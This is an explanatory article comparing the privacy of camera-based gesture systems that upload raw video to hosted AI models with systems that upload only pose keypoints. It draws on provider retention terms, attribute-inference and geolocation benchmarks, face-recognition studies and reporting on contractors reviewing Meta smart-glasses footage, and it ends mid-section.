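# Privacy of camera-based gesture systems when raw video goes to cloud AI models and when only pose data does

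## How camera-based interaction systems send data to hosted models

A camera-based gesture interface lets people control a device by moving their hands or bodies in front of a camera, and software turns those movements into commands. In one design, the device sends the footage over the internet to a hosted model, which is an AI model that runs on a provider's servers. In the other, a small program on the device locates the body's joints, and the device uploads only their positions. Either design can recognise a raised hand, but the first also uploads everything else the camera records.

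To process footage, a hosted model must be multimodal, which means it accepts images or video as well as text and responds in text or speech. Google, OpenAI and other companies sell access to such models for live use. A developer can have the model recognize hand signals by describing them in plain words, without collecting training footage.

A wall screen in the living room of a flat shared by four people might play music and show a calendar. Raising a palm pauses the music, and sweeping a hand sideways skips a song. The camera above the screen faces the sofa and feeds a hosted multimodal model. One evening, a resident sweeps a hand to skip a song while a visiting friend sits on the sofa behind them, next to a laptop showing a bank statement.

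### The gesture as video

The camera captures the hand and everything else in view, including both faces, the clothes, the furniture and the laptop. Unprocessed footage like this, whether video or still frames, is a raw recording.

The hosted model receives only a sample of the camera's video. Google's Live API, a service for real-time exchanges with its Gemini models, takes video as separate JPEG or PNG images at no more than one frame per second, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide* as of October 2026. Google also warns developers using Firebase, its app development platform, that this rate makes the service unsuitable for fast-changing video such as high-speed sport. The limit also affects quick hand signals. At one frame per second, a sweep lasting 0.4 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in a frame and cannot appear in two, so the model has no second position from which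 to judge its direction. A palm held up for a full second works better.

Sending only one frame per second hampers gesture recognition far more than it protects privacy. A face or a bank statement looks much the same from one second to the next, so a single frame can reveal either one, and four hours at this rate produces 14,400 images.

The sample program in Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams* captures a webcam frame, resizes it to 768 by 768 pixels without cropping it, compresses it as a JPEG, sends it, and waits one second before repeating. The program does not check whether anyone is gesturing, so an application that uses the code unchanged uploads the camera's full view for as long as the camera runs.

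Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* specifies a secure WebSocket, an encrypted internet connection that stays open in both directions. Encryption keeps out eavesdroppers on the network, but every computer that receives the frames along the way can read them. By default, Google authenticates only server-to-server connections, so the wall screen would send its frames to the developer's server, which would forward them to Google, unless the developer gave the screen a short-lived access token to connect directly.

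Some developers send video through another company, such as LiveKit, which sells software that carries live audio and video between apps and AI models. By default, according to LiveKit's *Gemini Live API* page, the software samples one frame per second while the user speaks and one every three seconds otherwise, which makes it poorly suited to silent hand signals. webrtcHacks, a site on real-time communication over the web, found that with OpenAI's real-time service, the app sends a continuous video stream and a gateway at OpenAI takes a snapshot from it when the user asks the model to look at something. OpenAI's servers therefore receive more footage than the model examines.

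During inference, the model processes its input and produces an answer. The Live API turns each second of video into 258 tokens, the units in which a model handles its input. According to Firebase's *Manage sessions for the Live API*, these tokens stay in the session's context window with the audio, any text and the model's own replies. The context window therefore holds the frame with the raised palm along with earlier frames of the same sofa. To skip the song, the model issues a function call, which is a request for the app to run a command the developer has defined, and the app then runs it.

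Google limits sessions with video to two minutes unless the developer extends them, and according to Firebase, each connection lasts about ten minutes. A screen that monitors a room all evening therefore has to compress its older context and reconnect repeatedly.

The last step is logging. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, as of November 2026 the platform cached customers' inputs in memory by default for up to 24 hours to speed up responses. When memory runs short, supported models also write values computed from those inputs to encrypted storage, with the same 24-hour limit. Developers can turn both off. A separate option, session resumption, lets an app continue a broken session where it stopped by storing text, audio and video for up to 24 hours. It is off by default, but developers whose screens reconnect every ten minutes have good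 reason to turn it on.

Providers also keep records to detect misuse, and the periods vary with the contract and even with the door through which the developer entered:

- On Google's cloud platform, the policy headed Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* lets the company log prompts that its automated checks find suspicious, and keep them for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default.
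- On the Gemini API for individual developers, Google's *Abuse monitoring* page gave a period of 55 days in early 2026 for prompts, outputs and any context sent along with them. It does not mention camera frames by name.
- OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer where the law requires it.

### The same gesture as pose data

In the second design, the wall screen runs pose estimation, which computes the positions of body or hand joints from an image. Each estimated position is called a keypoint and usually has a confidence score. A sequence of keypoints over time is called pose data, or a skeleton stream.

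Google's Pose Landmarker, a free tool that runs on phones, finds 33 numbered keypoints per body. Keypoint 0 is the nose, and 12, 14 and 16 are the right shoulder, elbow and wrist. In the sample output in Google's *Pose landmark detection guide for iOS*, the nose has an x of 0.638852, a y of 0.671197 and a z of 0.129959. The x and y are fractions of the image's width and height, and z is depth relative to the middle of the hips. The nose's visibility score, the likelihood that it is visible in the image, is above 0.999. The tool also returns a second set of coordinates in metres.

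The resident's sweep might look like this. The figures are invented, assume a square image, and count y downwards from the top edge.

| Time | Right shoulder (x, y) | Right elbow (x, y) | Right wrist (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.39, 0.63 |
| 0.3 s | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.34, 0.47 | 0.33, 0.36 |
| 0.6 s | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.34, 0.47 | 0.41, 0.385 |

A program can recognise the sweeping gesture just from the wrist rising above the shoulder and then moving across. But the same coordinates can also be used to work out the proportions of the resident's arm. In every row of the table, the distance from shoulder to elbow is about 1.06 times the distance from elbow to wrist. Removing those proportions would change the coordinates that record the gesture.

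In *STICKFIGURE*, Han and Wu (2026) built a camera that uses a small, cheap chip to send pose data instead of video. The chip takes a frame of 144 by 144 pixels, estimates 12 joints, corrects the elbows and wrists, and packs the result into a 76-byte record. The record holds the joint coordinates, a confidence value for each joint, information about packet order, and a check for transmission errors. The chip then discards the frame and keeps no history of images. Software elsewhere identifies the activity from the records. Before the camera goes into use, however, its makers adapt the pose estimator with a single photograph of the empty room.

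Twelve joints are enough to recognize an arm sweep but not a pinch between finger and thumb. Han and Wu exclude tasks that depend on faces, text or fine hand details. A system for finger gestures would upload more keypoints per hand.

When the wall screen sends only pose data, the upload no longer contains either person's face or clothes, the room, or the bank statement. It still contains body proportions, the way the resident moves, and the timing of each movement. *MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026) lists limb lengths, gait and posture among the cues to identity in such data, so a person can still be identified without the video. The data also show when somebody is in the room.

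How much a "pose only" system reveals depends on which outputs the developer uploads. Coordinates in metres give an estimate of a person's actual size, while image coordinates give mainly ratios. Google's Pose Landmarker can also output a mask that traces the body's outline, though this is off by default. Uploading the mask would reveal some of the detail that a skeleton leaves out.

### Who can see the data

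The trust boundary is the point past which the user no longer controls who sees the data. Han and Wu draw it around the camera's chip, leaving the network, the receiving software and any stored history of poses outside. Tussa, Heredia and Roy (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable*, extend it to include the owner's phone, which receives pictures from an ear-worn camera, runs every model itself and sends nothing to a cloud service. Other designs redact the footage before upload or process it in trusted hardware on the server.

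In either design, the boundary for the wall screen is its internet connection. The residents still have to trust the maker's software, because they cannot easily check that it deletes each frame, and an update could change what it sends.

The app developer is the first outside party that may receive the video. Its server may handle every frame, and it can turn on its own logging of requests and responses in Google Cloud. The next is the model provider, which may be two companies, one that hosts the model and one that made it. When a developer uses another company's most advanced models through Google's platform, Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the developer must also agree to share them with Anthropic.

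Providers process most data with software alone, though authorised staff may assess what automated checks flag. Contractors may also do this work. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes the human reviewers of Gemini conversations as employed by or contracted to Google. Even for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

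Outsiders such as intruders and courts can also gain access to the data. An intruder can steal whatever the developer, an intermediary or the provider has stored, and a court can order a company to hand over records or stop deleting them. Short retention periods limit what either can obtain, because deleted frames cannot be stolen or handed over. If a company has kept only pose data, an intruder or court can obtain only pose data from it.

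### Three harms

Being seen is the privacy harm that depends most on pictures. A video frame of a resident undressing exposes that person to anyone who views it, even if the viewer doesn't know their name. Pose data removes most of this exposure, but a moving stick figure can still show that two people are embracing or that one has fallen.

A person can be identified from a recording without anyone viewing it. Re-identification means working out which known person an unnamed recording came from. Linkage means working out that two recordings came from the same person, whether or not anyone knows who that is. A company that linked the wall screen's records to those from a gym's camera could follow a resident between the two without knowing their name, and a single named record would then identify the resident in all the linked records.

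The last harm is attribute inference, which means deducing facts such as age, health, income or location from a recording. The bank statement in the video makes this easy. An observer with only pose data would have to infer such facts from movement, such as a limp. Inference can harm users who haven't been identified, as when a service treats an unnamed user as old or ill, and it does more harm once somebody attaches a name to the data.

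A bystander is a person the camera records who is not using the system. In a living room, that includes guests, children, a cleaner and any flatmate who never wanted the system. Unlike the person who installed it, bystanders did not accept the terms or choose the settings, and they may not know that the camera sends data elsewhere. Tussa and colleagues limit the problem in their device by taking a single photograph after a spoken wake word. This is harder with gesture control, because the software has to be processing video before the user raises a hand.

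How well pose estimation protects bystanders depends on how the developer configures it. The Pose Landmarker detects one body by default, which keeps most bystanders out of the upload, although the body it detects may be a bystander's. A developer who raises the limit so that four flatmates can use the screen also collects pose data from their guests.

### How researchers measure identification

To test whether recordings reveal identity, researchers usually give a program recordings of a fixed group of people and have it name the person in each new one. Top-1 accuracy is the share of recordings for which the program's first guess is right. Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 2.5% among 40 people but 25% among the four flatmates. A program that scored 50% among 40 people would therefore be 20 times as accurate as random guessing.

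The score also depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose the wall screen's maker adds an anonymiser, a program that alters pose data to try to hide identity. Carr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker, both of whom already hold named recordings of the people in question, perhaps from an earlier enrolment or a leaked dataset. A passive attacker trains an identification model on those unaltered recordings and applies it to the anonymised stream. An adaptive attacker also has the anonymiser, or can at least send data through it, and trains a model on anonymised versions of the named recordings.

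A passive attacker may fail only because the altered data is unfamiliar to the model, even though it still contains cues to identity in another form. An adaptive attacker trains on altered data and so may learn to recognise those cues. The adaptive attacker is the more realistic threat to a consumer product, because anyone can buy the same wall screen and study its anonymiser.

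## Experiments on what models infer from raw video

An attacker does not need named recordings for attribute inference. Anyone with footage from the wall screen could give it to a multimodal model and ask how old the resident is, what they earn and where they live. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, put such questions to seven models and 60 people. They called the models' ability "superhuman", but their figures support a narrower claim.

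### A benchmark of everyday videos

The clips came from people in China who had already published them on platforms such as Bilibili, TikTok and YouTube. Zhang and colleagues kept 508 of 623 clips, and 58 of 63 people, after excluding footage that was static, blurred or unrelated to the person's own life. The median clip lasts about 26 seconds, and software detected a person in four-fifths of the clips. The task was to infer seven attributes of each clip's creator: gender, age bracket, education, marital status, monthly income, place of residence and occupation. Gender had two possible answers and occupation had 22, while place of residence was a free-text answer giving city, province and district.

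The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three from Alibaba's Qwen family, all from 2024 or 2025. The researchers gave each model either the full video, 15 frames sampled from it, or single frames one at a time. They told the models to answer "unknown" when the evidence was insufficient, and the abstention rate is the share of such answers.

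The human judges, whose average age was 23, each watched ten clips and could also answer "unknown". They covered only about 100 of the 508 clips, with six judgements per clip.

When given single frames and asked about occupation, GPT-4o-mini declined to answer 96.5% of the time. It was right in 76.86% of the answers it gave, compared with 29.88% for the human judges, who answered every question. At these rates, the model would name an occupation for 35 of 1,000 questions and be right 27 times, while the judges would be right 299 times.

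Even the 76.86% figure is hard to trace, because the main results table lists 45.00% for the same model on single frames, with an abstention rate of 84.71%. Zhang and colleagues say some of the model's other top scores came from a "single best frame". That may explain the gap, but an attacker would not know in advance which frame was best.

The table below uses those main results. Its last column multiplies accuracy by the share of questions answered, so an answer of "unknown" counts as wrong.

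| Attribute | Human judges | Highest model accuracy on questions answered (abstention rate) | Highest model score with "unknown" as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67.1% | 88.3% (56.5%) | 61.8% |
| Age | 55.7% | 72.8% (34.2%) | 48.0% |
| Education | 38.0% | 57.2% (28.7%) | 40.8% |
| Marital status | 47.6% | 88.3% (89.6%) | 25.0% |
| Monthly income | 22.8% | 58.1% (71.0%) | 25.0% |
| Location | 31.1%, or 20.9% with "unknown" as a miss | 45.1% (70.4%) | 27.7% |
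| Occupation | 29.9% | 68.3% (56.8%) | 31.9% |

Counted this way, people do better on gender, age and marital status. Models lead by two or three percentage points on education, income and occupation, and by about seven on location. Both model columns show the best result from 13 combinations of model and input for each attribute, which inflates the models' scores. But people who always guess also gain points by luck. Answering "single" every time would have scored about 52% on marital status, more than the judges scored.

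The label "superhuman" therefore fits a model that is allowed to skip cases. Such a model may be enough for a company profiling thousands of users, which can keep the confident answers and ignore the rest. For a particular household, the benchmark does not show that a model would do better than a stranger watching the same clip.

Telling which inferences are correct is also difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence correlated with its accuracy on gender when it was given sampled frames (0.626), but not when it was given full video. Qwen2.5-VL-72B tended to state higher confidence about occupation when it was wrong.

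### Which cues the models used

Zhang and colleagues shuffled the frames of each video to test whether Qwen2.5-VL-72B follows events over time. Shuffling lowered the model's accuracy on marital status from 72.00% to 61.11% and on occupation from 42.86% to 39.06%. Accuracy on gender and age barely changed, and accuracy on income rose from 17.65% to 22.73%. The researchers took the drop in marital status accuracy as a sign that the model relies on how people interact over the course of a clip.

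That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. In the main test, the same model declined to answer nearly 90% of the marital status questions on full video, so the drop may be based on only about 50 clips. The researchers mark none of the changes from shuffling as statistically significant. Across all attributes, 15 sampled frames beat single frames by 4.89 percentage points, while full video beat single frames by only 0.82 points, which was not significant.

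A gesture interface that uploads one frame per second therefore still sends most of the information these models use. Frames also remain a normal way to supply video to new models. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) gave time-labelled frames to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol because neither accepts video.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues hid every instance of one type of object and repeated the questions. Hiding people lowered accuracy by 7.15 points for occupation, 5.93 for age and 4.98 for gender. It made no significant difference for education, marital status, income or location, which suggests that those answers came mainly from the surroundings. Hiding televisions lowered accuracy on income by 4.97 points. The model had rated mobile phones as a major contributor to its location answers, but hiding them raised accuracy on location by 8.59 points, so a model's own explanation is a poor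 guide to what reveals personal information.

Pose extraction would remove the televisions, books and phones, which provided most of the cues these models used to infer income and location. The order of events would remain, as would some cues from the people themselves, since other programs can infer some attributes from body proportions and movement. Zhang and colleagues did not test models on pose data, so their benchmark does not measure how much pose extraction would reduce these inferences.

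The percentages do not transfer directly to a wall screen. The video selection excluded fixed scenes in which little changes, which are most of what a living-room camera records. Some cues also came from how the videos were filmed. In one case, a model inferred from slow, low-angle shots that the person behind the camera was a woman, and it inferred that she was single because no companion appeared. A fixed camera has no filming style, but over several weeks it would show whether a companion appears. Accuracy also varied with distance, averaging 43.86% on close-ups and 36.70% on long shots.

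Other differences could make video from a living room more revealing. People choose what they publish, and the contributors knew the purpose of the study, so they may have held back their most personal clips. The wall screen uploads video without anyone selecting it first. The benchmark also left out sound.

In a gesture system too, a model can draw inferences from the room as well as the person, and can do so from a few still frames. A model asked only to detect a raised palm will not normally output an estimate of the resident's income. But anyone with the stored frames can later prompt a model for one and try different wordings. Asking a model to reason step by step raised its accuracy on occupation from 32.45% to 42.87%.

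### Several pictures and combined details

A camera that runs every evening also collects many pictures of the same people. In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how additional photos affect what models can infer about a person. They collected ten photos for each of 251 people and had models infer 12 attributes, including income, health, daily routine and personality type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.2% with five photos per person, 72.5% with seven and 79.7% with ten.

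The researchers then broke the task into steps. A model described each photo, compared photos in groups of three, drew up a profile and answered follow-up questions about missing details. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 90.5%. Fifty people, who were allowed to use search engines, scored 75.5% on 50 of the profiles. They took about eleven and a half minutes per profile, compared with less than three and a half for the system.

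These scores look much higher than those on the video benchmark partly because Liu and colleagues gave credit for near misses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also graded the answers, including its own, on age, region, occupation and personality type. The participants had picked photos that hinted at the attributes. For the wall screen, the rise in scores from five photos to ten matters more than the final score. A hundred frames of the same sofa from one evening may add little, but a month of evenings would show different clothes, visitors and bedtimes.

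Details in a single picture can also reveal more together than each seems to alone. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device. None of them identifies the patient, but together they may narrow the patient's identity to a few people.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues sorted 22 kinds of detail into four levels of severity and used a formula to give each of 6,736 images a risk score from 0 to 1. They asked eight models to score the same images, which tests whether models recognise a privacy risk, not whether they can exploit it. Without guidance, GPT-5.2 scored images an average of 0.197 below the formula's scores, and Gemini 3 Flash 0.166 below. With the full classification scheme in the prompt, GPT-5.2's average shortfall shrank to 0.046 and Gemini 3 Flash's disappeared. The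 formula's scores depend on the researchers' scheme and on labels supplied by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers also told Gemini 3 Flash to assume that every face in 100 images was perfectly anonymised. The model still gave high scores to pictures with visible identity documents, but often rated medical scenes close to zero. A developer who used such a model to filter out sensitive frames before storage could miss a living room where a medicine box, a school uniform and a wall calendar together point to one family. Blurring faces would leave these objects visible, whereas pose extraction would remove them.

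### Where a picture was taken

Location is the inference with the most evidence from recent models. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) assembled 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the place. Gemini 3 Flash located 25.71% of them to within one kilometre and 58.48% to within 25 kilometres, for about 17 US cents per photo. GPT-5-mini located 16.95% and 48.38% to within the same distances.

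When the researchers simply asked GPT-5-mini for the location, it placed 7.62% of the photos within a kilometre. The figure more than doubled when they had it list the visual clues first, then narrow the search from country to street using web searches.

Small details seem to matter most for locating a photo precisely. Gemini 3 Flash mentioned signs in its reasoning for 69.2% of the photos it placed within a kilometre of their true location. It mentioned vegetation and climate more often when it could only find the general region. However, these are the model's own explanations, which have the same weakness seen with the mobile phones in the video benchmark.

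Shi and colleagues used only outdoor photos, so their results do not show how often a model could locate a living room. A view through the window might be enough, and a parcel label could give the address, but a plain wall would offer very little. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 810 images and found that web search and longer reasoning do not reliably help when visual clues are scarce. Models also scored up to 42.7% higher in some parts of the world than in others.

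Hiding the most obvious clue to a location may not help. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model identified a shopping street as being in Columbus, Ohio, citing a jeweller's shopfront. After the researchers erased the shopfront, the model used other clues and gave the same answer. Later sections cover more effective ways of altering images.

Xu and colleagues also compared eight models on one set of street photos. GPT-4o named the right city for 14.86% of them and GPT-5 for 32.16%. At street level, their accuracy was 2.77% and 13.45%. GPT-5 named the right country for 98.84%, but this means little because, according to Shi and colleagues, the set covers only California.

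Given that improvement between model generations, the everyday-video benchmark's figures probably understate what current models can infer about location, and perhaps about the other attributes. Nobody appears to have rerun the benchmark on models released in 2026, and no published result shows how large the difference is.

### Recognising faces: ability and refusal

A model may fail to identify a face because it lacks the ability, or because its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers have measured ability mainly in open models, which they can run on their own computers. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked 27 such models whether pairs of photos showed the same person. Half the pairs did, so guessing would score about 50%. The best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.10%, against 97.31% for a dedicated face recognition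 program. On a test with age gaps of 30 years, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 66.03% and the dedicated program 98.28%. Licences on the photo collections prevented the researchers from testing commercial models.

Models appear to match faces more accurately when they have more pictures of each person. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) compared sets of photos by averaging a model's scores over every pair. They reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a program accepts false matches as often as it misses true ones. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the rate was 34.39% on a collection with about four images per set and 8.54% on one with about 20. The researchers attribute the gap to the number of images, though the collections differ in other ways. A camera that uploads one frame per second sends 20 images of a face in about 20 seconds,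 but near-identical frames would be less useful than 20 separate photos.

Naming a face without a reference photo is a different task, because the model must have learned the face in training. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that the open model InternVL3.5-14B named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four photos of each, but never recognised the footballer Lionel Messi. It gave other men's names instead, which suggests inability rather than refusal. Most residents of a shared flat are far less famous, so a hosted model would be unlikely to name them from a frame alone, but it might match them to a labelled photo that someone supplied.

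Commercial developers have restricted identification by policy. In the *GPTV System Card*, which covers a 2023 model, OpenAI wrote that it hoped one day to let blind people use the model to identify others, while addressing concerns about privacy and bias. Until then, it steered the model to refuse such requests, and the model did so more than 98% of the time in tests that included photos of celebrities, members of Congress and company employees. The tests did not measure how many of the faces the model could have named.

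Later models behave less uniformly. *MMPB* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered "Unknown" when asked whether a person from a reference photo appeared in another picture. Its explanation cited safety rules rather than a lack of ability, but a model's account of its own behaviour doesn't prove either claim. In *Contrastive Privacy* (2026), researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to identify the people in a deliberately obscured photo of an actor. It named two other public figures rather than refusing, and gave different names when the researchers repeated the question.

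Whether a model refuses can also depend on the form of the request. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked Gemini and GPT which of two people was more likely to be gay, and Gemini refused 92% of the time and GPT 91%. When it asked for altered portraits instead, Gemini refused almost none of the requests and GPT refused between 17% and 30%. The portraits revealed the models' stereotypes but no facts about the people pictured.

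Some benchmarks combine a model's ability and its refusal policy in one score. *MultiPriv* (2025), which tests whether models can link scattered images and documents to one person, counts a refusal as a failure. Its score is a reasonable measure of what an ordinary user could get from a model, but a model that scores low may still be able to make the link.

A refusal also affects only that model's answers. The frames still contain the residents' faces, and anyone who obtains stored copies can run them through a dedicated face recognition program, which is more accurate than the open multimodal models and has no policy against identifying people.

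## What happened to recordings in deployed services

Once a company stores camera frames, its staff and contractors may look at them. The best-documented recent example involves Meta's smart glasses, which have a camera, a microphone and an AI assistant. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, according to *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026).

Where a picture is stored and who can see it depend on why the glasses took it. A photo or video taken for the gallery stays on the wearer's devices unless the wearer shares it or turns on cloud storage, which keeps a copy on Meta's servers for 30 days. When the wearer asks the assistant about something in view, the glasses take a separate picture for the assistant to analyse. That picture never appears in the gallery, but as of August 2026 Meta stored it and contractors could review and label it to train Meta's AI,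 according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* (2026). These pictures take much the same route as the wall screen's frames, from a camera in someone's home to a model on a company's servers.

### What annotators in Nairobi described

On February 27, 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into this labelling work, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses* (2026). Meta had hired Sama, an outsourcing company with offices in Nairobi. Sama's annotators drew boxes around objects in images, named the objects and checked transcripts to give Meta's systems correct examples to learn from.

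The reporters interviewed more than 30 Sama employees, who all asked for anonymity, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*. The workers described clips of people using the bathroom, undressing and having sex, as well as visible bank cards and pornography that wearers had been watching. One worker described seeing everything "from living rooms to naked bodies", according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*. Another doubted that the wearers knew they were filming, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording". Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, reports that a pair of glasses left on a bedside table filmed the owner's partner.

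Wearers may have sent some of these pictures accidentally. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* notes that the clips came from requests to the assistant, some of them unintended, not from the gallery.

All of these accounts are testimony. Sama had its workers sign non-disclosure agreements and banned phones and recording devices from the building, which protected the footage from leaks but also made it hard for anyone to bring out proof. One person is unlikely to have invented the accounts, given the number of interviewees and the different levels of the company they worked at.

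The evidence on face blurring is somewhat stronger, because people from both companies described the same fault. Former Meta employees told the reporters that software automatically blurs faces before annotators see them. The annotators said that some faces stayed visible, and a former Meta employee agreed that the software sometimes misses faces, especially in difficult light. Nobody gave a failure rate. Even perfect face blurring would not have hidden the bank card details or the naked bodies.

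The reporters also visited ten eyewear shops in Sweden. Many staff believed that all data stayed in the app on the owner's phone, but the reporters' tests showed that it did not. In a later question-and-answer sheet for shop staff, Meta acknowledged that contractors sometimes review what people share with its assistant. It also advised staff to acknowledge a customer's concern and then turn the conversation to photo privacy and the recording light.

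Meta took two months to answer the newspapers' questions, then described how data moves from the glasses to the app and referred to its terms. When the investigation came out, a spokesperson confirmed that contractors sometimes review what people share with the assistant and said Meta filters the data first. Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, noted that Meta's terms already allowed review that "can be automated or manual". The terms did not specify where the reviewers worked.

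### The end of the contract and the lawsuit

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation, according to a BBC report cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that the decision affected 1,108 workers, by Sama's count, and that they had six days' notice. It presents the workers as having lost their jobs for speaking out, which the timing fits but does not prove. Regulators in Britain and Kenya also opened investigations.

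In August 2026, four months after the contract's cancellation became public, a Meta spokesperson told Engadget that the company still sometimes used contractors to review what people share with the assistant.

On March 4, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed a class action in federal court in California against Meta and Luxottica of America, which makes the glasses. They allege that the companies advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" but did not disclose that footage went to a subcontractor in Kenya for labelling. Their original complaint relied on the Swedish investigation, so it does not independently confirm what the workers said.

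*‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs extended the case on August 31 to people who never bought the glasses but appeared in recordings. They argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed has not agreed to let Meta store the footage, show it to workers overseas and train AI on it, because Meta never tells bystanders that it does so. *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs as saying that no bystander anywhere had a chance to consent. Meta replied that it disagrees with the allegations and "will fight them".

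Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) explains that the small light on the front of its glasses comes on when a wearer takes photos or videos to keep, but stays off for some AI features. Bystanders may therefore not have known when the camera was in use. Meta reasons that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every exchange with the assistant, and instead promises steps such as removing key identifying information. On the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, the light comes on for every use of the camera and, according to the sheet for shop staff, stays on throughout a live AI session.

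On newer glasses, the light can be off for a photo that goes to Meta, even though it can be on for one that never leaves the wearer's phone. The protection that replaces the light depends on software to remove identifying details, and the annotators said Meta's face blurring did not always work.

By November, more than 70 people had sued over annotators viewing their private photos and videos, according to Komando. Senators Ron Wyden and Ed Markey had also asked Meta whether bystanders can ever have such data deleted.

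### The setting that limits storage

Bell reported in *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (September 24, 2026) that owners of Meta's glasses could now opt out of AI training on their visual data. The setting, called "Store visual data from AI experiences" in the Meta AI app, covers the pictures the glasses take when the wearer asks the assistant about something in view. If the owner turns it off, Meta does not store those pictures, show them to people or train on them, according to The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026). The owner may lose some features, such as visual reminders.

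The assistant still has to analyse each picture, so the switch limits what Meta keeps and does nothing about what the glasses capture. It also leaves several kinds of data alone:

- pictures that Meta processed before the owner turned the setting off
- voice recordings, which owners in the United States can delete but cannot stop Meta from storing
- anything the owner shares with the assistant through Messenger or Instagram
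- metadata, including text descriptions of a picture that the AI has written.

The descriptions can reveal private details even though they are called metadata. Meta could delete a picture of the sofa in the shared flat and keep a sentence about two people sitting beside a laptop with a bank statement on it. That sentence would be useless for face recognition, but it would preserve the kind of detail that attribute inference relies on.

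Only the owner can change the setting. The visiting friend on the sofa would have no way to check it.

### What Google promises for its glasses

Google announced protections for its Gemini-powered glasses in November 2026. When a wearer asks Gemini about a scene, the glasses should redact bystanders' faces before the model processes the image (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*). Google also promises to keep these images out of the user's Gemini history, ad targeting and AI training, whereas owners of Meta's glasses have to opt out of training.

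Google's other measures concern people who film others on purpose. Sensors should block photos and video meant for the gallery when someone covers or tampers with the recording light. Wearers must agree not to record people without permission, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks the rules. Its app store bans apps that use the camera to identify faces in real time.

Pogorelec describes the face redaction and tamper detection as design intentions and advises readers to test them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. Komando expected the first such glasses, from Samsung, to reach American shops in mid-December, so there is no public record of how they perform. Google's redaction may work poorly in bad light, as Meta's reportedly did, and it covers only faces. Private AI Compute, Google's hardened system for processing data on its servers, had not reached the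 glasses by November.

### What the model providers keep

The wall screen's developer would buy access to a hosted model under a business contract, which has stricter terms than those for consumer glasses. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training by default on data from its developer service, and Google and Anthropic make similar commitments to paying developers. The table compares the three companies' terms for paid developer services and gives the date each applied.

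| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on inputs | No (2025) | Only if the customer opts in (since March 2023) | Not by default (2025) |
| Usual retention | Up to 24 hours in a cache on Google Cloud (November 2026); 55 days in misuse logs on the Gemini API (early 2026) | Up to 30 days in misuse logs (since March 2023) | Up to 30 days (2025) |
| Retention of flagged inputs | Up to 90 days on Google Cloud (2026) | Longer than 30 days where the law requires it (2026) | Up to two years (2025) |
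| Who can get zero retention | Google Cloud customers who turn off caching and have an exemption from misuse logging (November 2026) | Customers whom OpenAI approves (2025) | Business customers with a separate agreement (2025) |

At all three companies, people may examine inputs that automated checks have flagged. Harmless footage from a living-room camera, such as a toddler after a bath, could trigger such a check. The frames most likely to reach a human reviewer could therefore include some of the most private.

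A developer's choice of model can override these terms, because Google Cloud logs all use of other companies' most advanced models.

Free Gemini API accounts had weaker privacy protection than paid ones. Under the 2025 terms, Google could use inputs from free accounts to improve its products, and human reviewers could read and annotate them after Google had removed the link to the developer's account. Google told developers not to submit sensitive or personal information this way. A hobbyist who ran the wall screen on a free account would break that rule by sending even one frame showing a flatmate. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google applied its paid terms on data use to free accounts too.

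The companies' own apps follow different rules again:

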